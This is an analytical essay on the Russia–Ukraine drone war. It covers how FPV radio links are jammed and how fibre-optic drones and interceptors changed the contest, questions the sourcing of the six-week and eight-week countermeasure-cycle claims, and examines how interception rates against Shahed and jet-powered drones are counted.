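A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio until it hits, so the drone usually has no other guidance if it loses the signal, whereas a guided shell that loses its satellite signal may still land near its target. But Ukrainian firms built these drones themselves and could change the radios without waiting for an American manufacturer to send a fix.

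Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which grew out of hobby drone racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, estimates that drones of all kinds caused less than 10 percent of frontline losses in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025. It cites an interview with a Ukrainian drone commander, so these figures are informed estimates rather than counts.

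### Two radio links

The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video link carries the camera's picture back. Drawing on visits to Ukrainian units, Watling (2025) noted in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that pilots need connections with almost no delay and must stay in one place while flying. A drone that stops receiving commands soon crashes or flies past its target. If the video link fails, the drone still responds, but the pilot can't see where to send it. Losing either link ends the flight for most drones, though some newer ones can finish the last few hundred metres by machine vision.

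A small jammer in a trench mainly threatens a drone's control link, because a jammer acts on the receiver and the receiver for commands is on the drone. The receiver for video is beside the pilot. Suppose the pilot, drone and jammer all transmit at equal power, and the drone has flown five kilometres to within 100 metres of the jammer. The pilot is 50 times as far from the drone as the jammer is, so the jamming reaches the drone 2,500 times stronger than the commands do. The pilot's video receiver is about five kilometres from both the drone and the jammer, so the jamming there is only about as strong as the video signal.

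Frequency hopping protects the video link less than the control link, because a picture contains far more data than steering commands. By the calculation given earlier for a message spread over ten megahertz, a control link of 10,000 bits per second could survive jamming about 1,000 times stronger than its signal, while a digital video link of five million bits per second could survive jamming only about twice as strong as its signal. Many FPV drones send analogue video, which anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can watch.

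Hills and buildings can break both links without any jammer, especially when the drone descends towards its target.

### The race for frequencies

Ukrainian soldiers had been adapting commercial drones for war since 2014. In spring 2022 the Mavic, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, let them watch Russian columns from eight to ten kilometres away. Russia responded with powerful jammers on trucks. By autumn 2022, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukrainian crews had added signal amplifiers, separate antennas and second batteries, and could fly 10.5 kilometres. An amplifier shrinks the area that a jammer protects but doesn't eliminate it. If a pilot transmits with four times the power, the jammer has to be twice as close to the drone to break the link.

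The trucks were less effective than many people had feared. Jeff Fischer, a former US Air Force electronic warfare officer, said captured Russian systems did very well on American test ranges, with American-trained crews and good technical support. He said they did much worse in combat, where maintenance was patchy and crews were tired and under-trained. Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023) reported his remarks from that year's conference of the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare.

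FPV attack drones arrived in early 2023. Ukraine pioneered them and Russian forces soon followed, according to a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. The drones could attack a single vehicle or trench anywhere along the front, and no army had enough jamming trucks to protect them all. So during 2023 jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tons to devices of one to 30 kilograms that a soldier could carry or mount on a vehicle. Specialists also listened for the drones' signals so the jammers could concentrate on the frequencies in use.

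Early FPV drones used standard hobby equipment, so a small jammer could counter many of them by blocking a few well-known bands. Pilots then moved to other bands. Breaking Defense reported that by late 2023 they were constantly adjusting their control frequencies, and some were sending commands through a second drone. A relay drone can fly high enough to have a clear path to both the pilot and the attack drone. It also transmits from closer to the attack drone, which reduces the jammer's advantage.

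As in Iraq, a jammer that covered more bands had less power for each. One remedy was to make jammers with interchangeable parts, so that when the other side moved to a new band, soldiers could quickly replace one part and keep the rest. By 2025, according to Watling, armies had largely replaced big dedicated jamming vehicles with scattered antennas and power units built this way.

Soldiers also began to intercept the analogue video that FPV drones broadcast. The Ukrainian Week reported that more and more troops were getting detectors for it. These detectors alert soldiers to a nearby drone and show them what it is approaching. Watling found that Ukrainian units used intercepted video to coordinate their countermeasures.

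In late 2023 Ukraine was losing an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month, or roughly 160 to 330 a day. By 2026 it was using nearly 15,000 a day, according to a French Senate report by Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), *Rapport d’information sur les drones*. An FPV drone doesn't come back whether it hits or misses, so monthly losses are a poor measure of how well jamming works. The monthly share of flights ended by jamming would be a better one, but nobody seems to have published it. There also seems to be no public record of when each side moved to each new band, which would show how long a frequency usually lasted.

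### Where the eight weeks and the six weeks come from

Writers on the war usually report either that equipment needs an upgrade about every eight weeks or that finding a countermeasure takes six weeks on average.

The eight-week figure comes from two speakers at the 2023 conference. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, who ran the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, said that a team producing version 1.1 of something had eight weeks before it needed version 1.2. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer, showed a series of drones and said, "Whatever I show you becomes obsolete in the next two months." Breaking Defense combined these remarks into one rate. Both men knew the subject well, but neither gave data in the published account. Kalinin also headed Infozahyst, a Ukrainian electronic warfare company (ESD, *Beyond the drone line*, 2025), so he had a commercial interest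 in how often armies replaced their equipment.

The six-week figure passed through more sources. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) opened with it on 25 October and credited a French parliamentary committee. This was the Senate committee for which Le Gleut and colleagues had written in July, attributing the figure to the French armed forces staff. General Marc Le Bouil, who was in charge of France's air defence, had already used it on 12 November 2025, at a National Assembly hearing recorded in Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 17* (2025), but he gave no source.

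| Who | Date | What takes that long | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | 2023 | From one version of the equipment to the next: eight weeks | None |
| Kalinin | 2023 | Until each drone shown is obsolete: two months | None |
| Le Bouil | November 2025 | From a new drone technology to a countermeasure, on average: about six weeks | None |
| Le Gleut and colleagues, main text | July 2026 | From an innovation to its spread or to a countermeasure: about six weeks | French armed forces staff |
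| The Canadian Press | October 2026 | From a new technology to a countermeasure, on average: six weeks | French parliamentary committee |

The six-week claim became firmer as it was repeated. The main text of the Senate report gives six weeks as the approximate time for either an innovation to spread or a countermeasure to be developed. The summary, published in English as *The Drone War*, mentions only the countermeasure and calls the six weeks an estimated average. The Canadian Press then wrote that the committee had "documented" it. An average requires a list of cases, and none of these sources mentions one. The French staff may have an unpublished list, but for now both figures are practitioners' estimates.

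Other sources use similar figures to measure different things. EGE's *Analyse des BITD émergentes et concurrentes de la France à l'export*, a student report from a French business school, gives six weeks for the whole process of designing, testing and fielding a weapon. A European Parliament report described in Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* puts Ukraine's innovation cycles at three to six months, two to four times as long. These figures need not conflict, because a countermeasure can be a changed setting, while an innovation cycle may include a new aircraft. For the same reason, figures of eight weeks in 2023 and six in 2026 do not show that the countermeasure cycle became a quarter shorter.

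Kalinin's figure of two months is a time to counter, while Crawford's eight weeks is how often a developer has to deliver. Neither figure gives the time to replace, which depends on whether the next version is ready when the old one stops working.

Neither figure can apply to whole drones. Ukrainian companies produced more than two million FPV drones in 2024, or about 300,000 every eight weeks, and the army can hardly have discarded its stock six times a year. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, told The Canadian Press that the hardware was relatively simple but that software and communications could stop working within six or eight weeks. His account is more plausible and resembles what happened in Iraq, where the jammers lasted for years but their threat loads lasted for weeks.

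### A cable instead of a radio

When Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, they had identified all the frequencies that Russian drones there were using and brought enough jammers to block them, according to *Russia Turns To Fiber Optic Drones, Ukraine Looks For Response* (Oncea, 2025). The jamming disrupted Russia's reconnaissance and FPV drones. By 20 August, two weeks after the incursion began, *Russia Deploying Fiber-Optic Drones In Kursk* (SOFX, 2024) was reporting that Russia had deployed fibre-optic drones, which jammers could not stop.

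Fibre-optic drones unwind a thin glass fibre behind them as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture as light. A jammer works by adding noise at a radio receiver. This link has no radio receiver at either end, so increasing the jammer's power or widening its band makes no difference. The drone also gives off no radio signal that could reveal where it or its pilot is, as Noah Sylvia explained in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024). Radio detectors therefore gave troops no warning of these drones. Sylvia added that experts could recognise them in Russian videos because the picture stayed clear where an ordinary drone's would have broken up.

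The cable also kept drones connected where hills or buildings would have blocked a radio signal. Kostiuk and colleagues describe fibre-optic drones flying with a stable connection just above the ground, along trenches and inside buildings.

A spool of fibre makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and the drone can fly no farther than its cable reaches. Kostiuk and colleagues say the cables used in 2024 were 5 to 15 kilometres long. They put the usual range of Russian fibre-optic drones at 10 to 25 kilometres by early 2026, with a few reports of 50 or 65 kilometres.

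Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones widely, but others may have had the idea earlier. A Ukrainian radio specialist said developers had demonstrated one to Ukraine's military in 2022, but the military showed no interest. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), a ten-kilometre spool then cost about $3,000, nearly ten times as much as a standard FPV drone, and the General Staff judged the idea "impractical".

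That was a reasonable judgment at the time. With its spool, the drone would have cost about 11 times as much as a radio drone, so it would have had to be 11 times as likely to hit to match the radio drone's cost per hit. That was impossible if half of all radio drones reached their targets. If jamming cut their success to 5 percent, a fibre-optic drone would break even at 55 percent, so the cable became more worthwhile as jammers improved. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* likewise reports that Kyiv at first saw no need for these drones and changed its mind as jamming improved.

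| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukrainian developers demonstrate a fibre-optic drone to the military |
| March 2024 | Ukrainian developers unveil another, the Banderyk-Lenta |
| Spring 2024 | Russian forces start using fibre-optic drones in Ukraine |
| August 2024 | Russian forces use them on a large scale in Kursk |
| November 2024 | Russia begins a large increase in production |
| 2025 | Fibre-optic drones are in mass use |

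Oncea called Kursk the first known use of these weapons in combat, but CEPA and the Association of Old Crows both date Russia's first use to the spring, and the Association says Ukraine followed shortly afterwards. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* mentions sporadic use as early as 2022. The sources agree more closely on when large-scale use began. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, also dates it to August 2024. That month, the governor of Russia's Novgorod region announced that the army was using a local model, the Prince Vandal of Novgorod, "at scale" in Kursk, as Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews.

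Russia needed only about two weeks to respond to the jamming in Kursk because it had already been using the replacement elsewhere for months. Iraqi bomb-makers who already had another trigger available had the same advantage. Ukraine also had the idea but lacked the production, and took at least two years to get from the demonstration to wide use.

### Nets, guns and attacks on crews

Fibre-optic drones have no radio signal to jam, so defenders had to find them by sight, heat or sound and stop them physically. In October 2024, Euromaidan Press listed countermeasures that experts were considering, including acoustic and infrared sensors, net launchers, shotguns and netting above positions. Its later article *Russia’s fiber-optic drones dodge jamming* reported that Ukrainian troops were hunting the drones by infrared and sound.

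Nets became one of the most visible countermeasures, and in 2025 Ukrainian authorities were installing them along several highways in the Donetsk region. *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, quotes the head of the regional administration saying that Russian drones "fully control" some of these roads. He added that FPV drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, were making it difficult to deliver humanitarian and medical aid to three towns. The nets may have reduced losses, but they had not made the roads safe.

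Extra protection on vehicles helped somewhat. Watling reported that a suitably modified armoured vehicle could take 10 to 15 FPV hits and suffer only repairable damage. Such protection does little for soldiers on foot or supplies in a pickup truck.

Both armies also used drones to bring down other drones, including the cheap Ukrainian interceptors that Mick Ryan described. In August 2026, at a sales demonstration for NATO officials in Latvia, a manufacturer's interceptor that could fly at 350 kilometres an hour destroyed its target. The demonstration took place under cloudy skies against one drone that the crew expected, so it is weak evidence of how interceptors perform against small drones flying close to the ground.

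Attacking the pilots works against any kind of drone. During 2025 Russian forces systematically searched for Ukrainian drone crews, jammers and radars and struck them with artillery, glide bombs and drones, including fibre-optic ones. Forces News' *Don't rely on drones to win future battles, RUSI warns UK military* reports Justin Bronk of RUSI as saying that more Ukrainian drone operators died that summer because Russia was targeting their hiding places. Pilots who use cable are harder to find from their radio signals, but Watling notes that the enemy can detect and strike them too.

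These attacks reduce the drones' reach even if the crews survive. FPV crews typically work 10 to 15 kilometres behind their own front line (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A crew 12 kilometres back with a 15-kilometre cable can reach at most three kilometres beyond the line. If the enemy forces the crew back another three kilometres, it can no longer hit anything beyond the line. This helps explain why, in Ukrainian military data that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills were within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions.

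None of these measures had sharply reduced the effect of fibre-optic drones across the front by mid-2026. In February of that year Sutea still described them as critical equipment for both armies. In July Le Gleut and colleagues concluded that no single solution could deal with every kind of drone, and Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) said that no army had found a weapon that stops drones. The period from August 2024 to July 2026 is 23 months, or about 100 weeks, over 16 times the supposed average. However, no hit rates for fibre-optic drones have been published, so the rates could have fallen substantially in some sectors without anyone outside the armies noticing.

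### Why the cable outlasted a change of frequency

A drone that moves to a new frequency still has a radio receiver that can be jammed. The defenders already have people listening for signals, firms making jammers and soldiers who know how to use them, so they need only a new setting or a new part. None of this works against a drone controlled through fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. Ukraine had about 300 companies working on electronic warfare, according to the trade website Electronics360, and their main products were useless against these drones.

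Physical defences are also harder to spread. A jammer protects everything within its range and moves with its vehicle, while a net protects only the stretch of road it covers, so every kilometre has to be netted separately. A soldier with a shotgun has a few seconds to notice, aim at and hit the drone. Improving one net or shotgun doesn't help the next trench, whereas a good new jammer setting can be copied to every jammer of that type.

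Attackers' responses to physical defences have often been cheap too. Flying higher is free, and repainting a drone, as Russian crews did to escape interceptors, costs almost nothing.

Attackers in Iraq had returned to command wire to escape the jammers, but they had to accept a worse weapon, whereas fibre-optic cable improved the Russian drones. The cable could be 15 kilometres long and was almost invisible, and the pilot was far beyond the reach of anyone on the ground. The Russians gave up some speed and payload but got a clearer picture and better control at low altitude.

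Jammers remained useful after drones began to use fibre-optic cable. Watling found in 2025 that jamming could still deny an area to radio-controlled FPV drones and was part of every operation. As with radio triggers in Iraq, much of the benefit lay in keeping a cheap weapon out of use. Kostiuk and colleagues write in their summary that the cable "rendered obsolete" the electronic warfare race, but elsewhere they say that it only partially neutralised the equipment. The second claim fits the evidence better.

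The long life of the cable also shows why an average time to counter can mislead. Suppose opponents counter 49 of 50 new drone technologies in four weeks each and the last in two years. The average is (49 × 4 + 104) ÷ 50 = 6 weeks. Someone who planned for every new weapon to last six weeks would be off by two weeks for 49 of them, but by almost two years for the other.

Competition over radio links continued while fibre-optic cable was in use. By August 2025, Russian forces had begun using larger drones to carry FPV drones behind the Ukrainian front, according to ISW. On 22 August, Ukrainian forces reported shooting down an Orlan reconnaissance drone carrying two FPV drones, the first they had seen used this way. A carrier extends an FPV drone's range without a longer cable, but it is a larger target.

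### From the crew to the workshop

A fix for a jammed drone could start with its crew. A Canadian colonel told The Canadian Press that Ukrainian soldiers used programming and 3D printers to modify drones at the front. Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, attributed this partly to reforms after 2014 that gave junior officers and sergeants more authority, so that soldiers did not have to "wait for a general somewhere in headquarters".

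When crews could not fix a problem themselves, engineers took it on. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers who worked within Ukrainian units and refined radio and fibre-optic drones with private developers. DK Unity, the company behind the interceptor shown in Latvia, had a partner firm in Kyiv that worked with more than 100 combat units and passed on their comments every week. Weekly comments leave time for several attempts at a fix within a six-week cycle. Reports on the Excalibur shell had taken far longer to reach anyone who could change it.

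Ukraine's drone companies were small and spread over many workshops. According to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), designs could go from prototype to the front within weeks, and Russian strikes had failed to do serious damage to such a scattered industry.

A design still needed the state to become standard equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation led the creation of Brave1, an agency that serves as the main entry point for more than 2,000 start-ups and smaller firms. It gives grants, helps find investors, arranges the codes that NATO armies use to catalogue equipment, and puts developers in touch with the officials who draw up purchasing lists. Charities raised money for equipment and trained large numbers of soldiers. But the government could afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could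 produce, so a successful design could reach only some of the units that wanted it.

Russia's system was more top-down. According to GIS Reports, captured equipment and intercepted communications suggested that Russia innovated more slowly but produced designs in volume once they were proven. Fibre-optic drones fit that description well, but they are only one case, and an unusual one, because the obstacle was the supply and price of cable, not the design.

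Ukraine's speed left it with a great variety of equipment. Small Wars Journal calls it a "zoo" of systems and says few FPV munitions are standardised, which makes it hard for units to share equipment and keep it supplied, reliable and safe. An improvement to one model may not help a unit that flies another. The Americans in Baghdad had the same trouble with 14 varieties of jammer, but they had one spreadsheet that covered them all.

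The variety also caused radio interference. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukraine's electronic warfare was less centralised than Russia's and harder to coordinate. According to Watling, commanders had to plan down to platoon level to keep jammers on a few vehicles from blocking their own unit's radios and those of neighbouring units. Aggressive jamming before an assault also interfered with Ukraine's own FPV drones, so units relied more on artillery for that part of the attack.

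A fix that spreads slowly loses much of its value. If a new frequency works for six weeks after its first use, a unit that gets it immediately benefits for six weeks, a unit that gets it four weeks later benefits for two, and a unit that gets it after six weeks receives equipment that the enemy can already jam. Crawford and Kalinin probably described the rate at which the best Ukrainian units adapted, so the average unit may have been much slower. Patt's comparison of drone units with and without their own programmers also suggests such a gap.

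For the same reason, Kazocins warned NATO countries against filling warehouses with Ukraine's best drones, and Le Gleut and colleagues recommended paying for factory capacity instead of stockpiles.

Training people took longer than changing radios. A Ukrainian instructor told Kostiuk and colleagues that armies must begin training early because nobody can shorten it. The instructor thought training should aim less at a skill for life than at the ability to adapt and improvise in several fields at once. That ability could stay useful when frequencies changed, like the knowledge of radio that American engineers drew on for each new threat load.

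## Long-range attack drones and Ukrainian air defence

Unlike the FPV drones at the front, most of the drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities have no pilot. The most common is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia also builds under the name Geran. It flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that its crew set before launch, then explodes on its target. A jammer can mislead its satellite navigation, but shooting it down is the surest way to stop it. The two sides have therefore competed mostly on height, speed and numbers, which take longer to change than radio frequencies.

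Ukraine regularly publishes how many long-range attack drones Russia launched and how many Ukraine stopped, so the effect of each change is easier to follow than it is at the front.

### From 60 percent to 95 percent

Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in autumn 2022. By 6 October it had launched 86, and Ukraine had destroyed 60 percent of them, according to a General Staff officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Most of Iranian Shahed drones Russia used already destroyed* (2022). The drones were slow and flew low, so Ukraine could use mobile teams with machine guns on trucks, and later a network of microphones that picked up the sound of their engines. By late December 2023 Ukraine had shot down about 2,900 of 3,700, or 78 percent, according to Air Force figures in The Jerusalem Post.

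Ukraine also jammed the drones' satellite navigation. In ABC News' *Russia launches its biggest drone barrage against Ukraine in 7 months* (July 2024), Ukrainian aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi said jamming made the drones fly higher, where Ukrainian aircraft could shoot them down more easily. Russia fitted the drones with antennas that are harder to jam. No published interception rate isolates the effect of the jamming or of these antennas.

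In the second half of 2024 Russia launched many more drones and mixed in cheap imitations, which use up the defenders' time and ammunition. According to General Staff figures reported in *October was record-breaking month for Russian drone launches* (Romanenko, 2024), Ukraine shot down 3,063 of 4,300 drones, or 71 percent, from August to October. That is lower than 78 percent, but some of the drones that were not shot down disappeared from radar, and only 5 percent of October's drones hit a target directly.

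Russian crews then flew the drones higher. According to Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps, Shaheds had long flown below one kilometre, where its gun teams could hit them, but later began crossing the front at two to three kilometres. The corps responded with interceptor drones, which shot down nine of 16 Shaheds in September, apparently in 2025.

Interceptors took most of a year to raise the national interception rate. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said they had downed hundreds of Shaheds in a single week, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* (2025). But the overall rate fell during 2025. It was 80.2 percent in December and 90 percent in March 2026, as Kossov (2026) reported in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. Interceptor crews flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi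 (2026) in *A war of drones*. In May Serhii Beskrestnov, a Defence Ministry adviser, put the rate for one recent raid at about 95 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception*.

| Date | Russian change | Ukrainian answer | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | First Shahed raids | Gun teams, later with microphones | 60% of the first 86, then 78% of all to December 2023 |
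| By July 2024 | Higher flight under jamming, better antennas | Aircraft | No separate figure |
| Autumn 2024 | Decoys and mass launches | Jamming as well as guns | 71% shot down, with 5% direct hits in October |
| 2025 | Bigger raids, flights at 2 to 3 km | Interceptor drones | 80% in December 2025, 90% in March 2026, about 95% in one raid in May |
| Summer 2026 | Jet engines | Aircraft, missiles, faster interceptors | 52% of jets in August, 77% in late November |

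Ukraine took more than three and a half years to raise the share of long-range attack drones it stopped from 60 percent to 95 percent. Progress was much faster towards the end, when the share getting past the defences halved between December and March.

### Jet engines

Russia already had a replacement in the jet-powered Geran. In May Beskrestnov predicted that Russia would build more of them and choose targets nearer the border. In June General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned for half of its long-range attack drones to have jet engines, according to Janes. An industry representative put the share at about 15 percent at the time. Harasym and colleagues nevertheless blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. If Syrskyi knew of the plan in June, the problem was probably that nobody acted on the warning early enough, much as with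 Britain and the infrared trigger.

Khrapchynskyi said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold* that a gun team used to have about a minute to detect and engage a Shahed, but had about six seconds against a jet-powered drone. The jet-powered drones are about three times as fast as the standard model, according to thepublic.info, but that speed alone would only cut the time to about 20 seconds. The rest of the reduction probably comes from altitude, because a gun can reach a high-flying drone only while it is almost overhead.

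The table covers the jets through 2026. For August, September and October, Ukraine published the number it shot down. The launch figures for September and October are estimates, made by dividing each month's number shot down by the reported interception rate.

| Period | Jets launched | Shot down | Rate | Not shot down, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | About 350 | Not published | | |
| July | About 1,500 | Not published | | |
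| August | About 2,800 | 1,460 | 52% | 43 |
| September | About 3,500 | 1,935 | 55% | 53 |
| October | About 4,100 | 2,688 | 66% | 45 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77.4% | 36 |

The August losses are from ZN.ua's *Майже 1500 реактивних «шахедів» за місяць* (2026), and the September losses are from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). The September rate, from Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), is the least reliable number in the table because it was reported on 27 September and may not cover the whole month.

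The October figures are better supported because two official counts agree. The General Staff's release, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), lists 6,473 Shaheds launched and 4,859 destroyed, and says 66 percent of the jet-powered drones and 89 percent of the propeller-driven ones were destroyed. If the 2,688 jets destroyed were 66 percent of those launched, Russia launched about 4,073 jets and 2,400 propeller drones. The two rates then imply 4,824 drones destroyed in total, within 1 percent of the General Staff's figure.

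Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, concluded that Ukraine had removed much of the jets' advantage by the time Russian factories had greatly expanded production. He calculated that at the summer's interception rates, 450 to 563 of the jets launched in the week of 22–28 November would have escaped, instead of 255. Ukraine had become better at stopping each drone, but Russia was launching about 160 jets a day by then, up from 90 in August, so the number escaping fell only from 43 a day to 36.

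### How long the recovery took

According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*, nearly half the jets were still getting past the defences on 6 October. By the last week of November the share was 23 percent, so Ukraine appears to have halved it in seven weeks.

Seven weeks is probably too short, because the October figure looks too pessimistic. The General Staff's interception rate for the whole month was 66 percent, and the rate was much higher on some days around then. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) describes a daytime raid on 30 September, and NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) gives an outside expert's figure for 7 October, the day after Mukhina's article. As late as 27 October, however, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet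 drones* (Murdoch, 2026) attributed an overall rate of nearly 60 percent to the General Staff, with 80 percent in some attacks. These figures can all be roughly right. If a quarter of October's jet drones came on days when Ukraine stopped 82 percent, it must have stopped about 61 percent of the rest to average 66.

Monthly totals smooth out the good and bad days. The share of jets not shot down fell from 48 percent in mid-August to 23 percent in the week centred on 25 November. It halved in a little over 14 weeks, close to the three months that the previous halving took, against mostly propeller drones. The share reached 23 percent 21 weeks after the start of July, when the jets began to arrive in large numbers. If halving the share counts as a sharp reduction, countering the jets took about five months.

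Ukraine's interception rate has not yet returned to its May level. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each week, it would reach 95 percent in early February 2027. If instead the share getting through kept halving every 14 weeks, it would reach 95 percent in about July. From 28 November to 4 December, Russia launched more than 1,750 drones, over two-thirds of them jets, and Ukraine stopped more than 900 of the jets, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026). That is roughly 77 percent again, with no further gain, though one week is too short to show that progress has stalled.

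Muchitsch credits engineers who developed new equipment and manufacturers who set up production lines. The dates only partly fit that explanation. In early September Zelensky was still talking about prototypes of fast interceptors, and on 23 October Harasym and colleagues wrote that manufacturers had yet to refine and mass-produce them. By then the rate had risen by more than ten points. Much of that gain must have come from weapons Ukraine already had, including missiles and F-16 and Mirage fighters.

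Some of the weapons Ukraine uses against the jet-powered drones are expensive. UNITED24 Media reported that they include Patriot missiles, which are scarce. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argued that the jets threatened the cheap layer of defence that kept Ukraine's missile defences affordable, though they did not defeat the missile defences themselves. A 66 percent interception rate would leave Ukraine worse off if it depended on Patriots than if it came from interceptor drones, but nobody has published how many jets each weapon shot down.

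### What an interception rate counts

All these figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to appear effective to its own public and in need of help to its allies. The definition of an interception may affect the figures more than these motives do. On the night of 28 June 2025, Russia launched 477 drones. Ukraine shot down 211, and another 225 "failed to reach their targets", according to an Air Force statement reported by Novaya Gazeta Europe. The interception rate was 44 percent counting only the drones shot down, and 91 percent counting both groups.

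Some of those 225 may have lost their way because of jamming, and others may have been decoys that ran out of fuel. Daily reports from 2024 listed such drones as "locationally lost". 112.ua's *The General Staff reported how many enemy drones were shot down* (2024) explains that they had disappeared from radar, probably because of electronic warfare "or other reasons". The losses attributed to jamming include an unknown number of drones that would have failed anyway.

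Decoys can also distort comparisons between months. The Defence Ministry's announced total of air targets destroyed rose by about 70 percent, from more than 4,700 in September 2026 to more than 8,000 in October, but the two lists grouped drones differently. The September list had a line for Shaheds alone, while the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) combined propeller Shaheds with Gerberas and Parodiyas, cheaper drones that Russia uses largely as decoys. The total for missiles and Shaheds alone rose by about 5 percent, from 4,807 to 5,055, using the General Staff's figure for Shaheds in October.

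The General Staff made a similar change. Its October figures covered only Shaheds and gave an overall rate of 75 percent. Its late November figures included decoys and gave 83 percent. The rate for jets is safer to compare because the decoys are not counted as jets, though some reports count only the jets that Ukraine shot down and others also count those it jammed.

The mix of jets may have changed as well. Ihor Fedirko, who heads Ukraine's defence industry council, told Janes in June that it was difficult to tell which jet model a drone was unless someone shot it down. The Defence Ministry gives the jets' speed as around 400 kilometres an hour, but the newest Geran can reach 600. If Russia sent more of the slower models in November than in August, the rate could have risen without any improvement in the defences. If it sent more of the fastest ones instead, Ukraine improved more than the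 figures show.

The share of drones reported shot down in a single night can shift by several points depending on when the Air Force counts them. On the morning of 1 November it reported shooting down 371 of 433 drones, or 86 percent, but more than 40 were still in the air, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). Among the drones whose fate was known, the rate was at least 94 percent.

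Large raids can lower the interception rate because each defending unit can engage only so many targets at once. Suppose the defences around a city can engage 100 jets a night and hit 80 percent of those. They stop 80 percent of a raid of 100 but only 40 percent of a raid of 200. In late August Russia launched about 800 jets in four days, most of them at Kyiv, which probably contributed to that month's low rate. The good results of early autumn came partly from small raids. On 1 October Ukraine stopped over 83 percent of the jets, but Russia launched only 97 drones of all kinds that day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026).

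Fog and low cloud should also make the defence less effective, because gun teams aim largely by sight and interceptor pilots rely on cameras. No published series breaks the rates down by weather. If autumn weather made the defenders' job harder, the rise between August and November understates how much they improved.

Independent compilers can check the arithmetic in official figures but can seldom verify the underlying events. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 Russian drones on November nights and reported that 82 percent were shot down, in line with the official weekly figures. The same summary lists at least 159 Russian missiles launched but at least 194 destroyed, so the two counts are inconsistent.

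### Why these cycles take months

A crew can change an FPV drone's radio in a workshop near the front, but Russia needed a different engine, an airframe that could withstand the speed, and factories to produce both in order to make a Shahed three times as fast. Harasym and colleagues describe new assembly buildings being built through 2026 at Alabuga, in Russia's Tatarstan region, and a Chinese state company supplying 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre.

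The launch figures probably track production closely. Yurii Ihnat, an Air Force spokesman, said Russia was using the jets almost as soon as they left the production line. Launches more than quadrupled from June to July and almost doubled in August, then grew by about a quarter in September and less than a fifth in October. In June, Russia launched only about a dozen jets a day, so the gradual build-up gave Ukraine a few weeks of warning and practice.

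Switching to jet-powered drones may have reduced Russia's drone output. In July Beskrestnov noticed that Russia was launching fewer Shaheds in total and suggested that factories were switching to the new type. Harasym and colleagues took the same decline as a sign that the interceptors had won that round. Both could be true, since heavy losses would have given Russia a reason to switch.

Ukraine also had to build new equipment. Interceptors that can catch propeller drones are too slow to catch jet drones, so Ukraine needs a new design, and crews need earlier warning to launch in time. If it takes three attempts to bring down one jet, 160 jets a day require 480 interceptors a day, or more than 14,000 a month. A successful prototype in September was still far from production on that scale.

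Russia introduced new weapons before Ukraine had fully countered the jets. Over the summer it began using the Banderol, a small cruise missile about as fast as the fastest Geran, and Ukraine shot down 143 of them in October. Muchitsch reports that Russia also began using the Filin, another fairly cheap missile, towards the end of summer. Russia has used far fewer of either missile than of the jets. It also seems to expect the jets to remain useful. Zoria, citing Russian documents that Zelensky described, reported that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on more jets and similar weapons in 2027.

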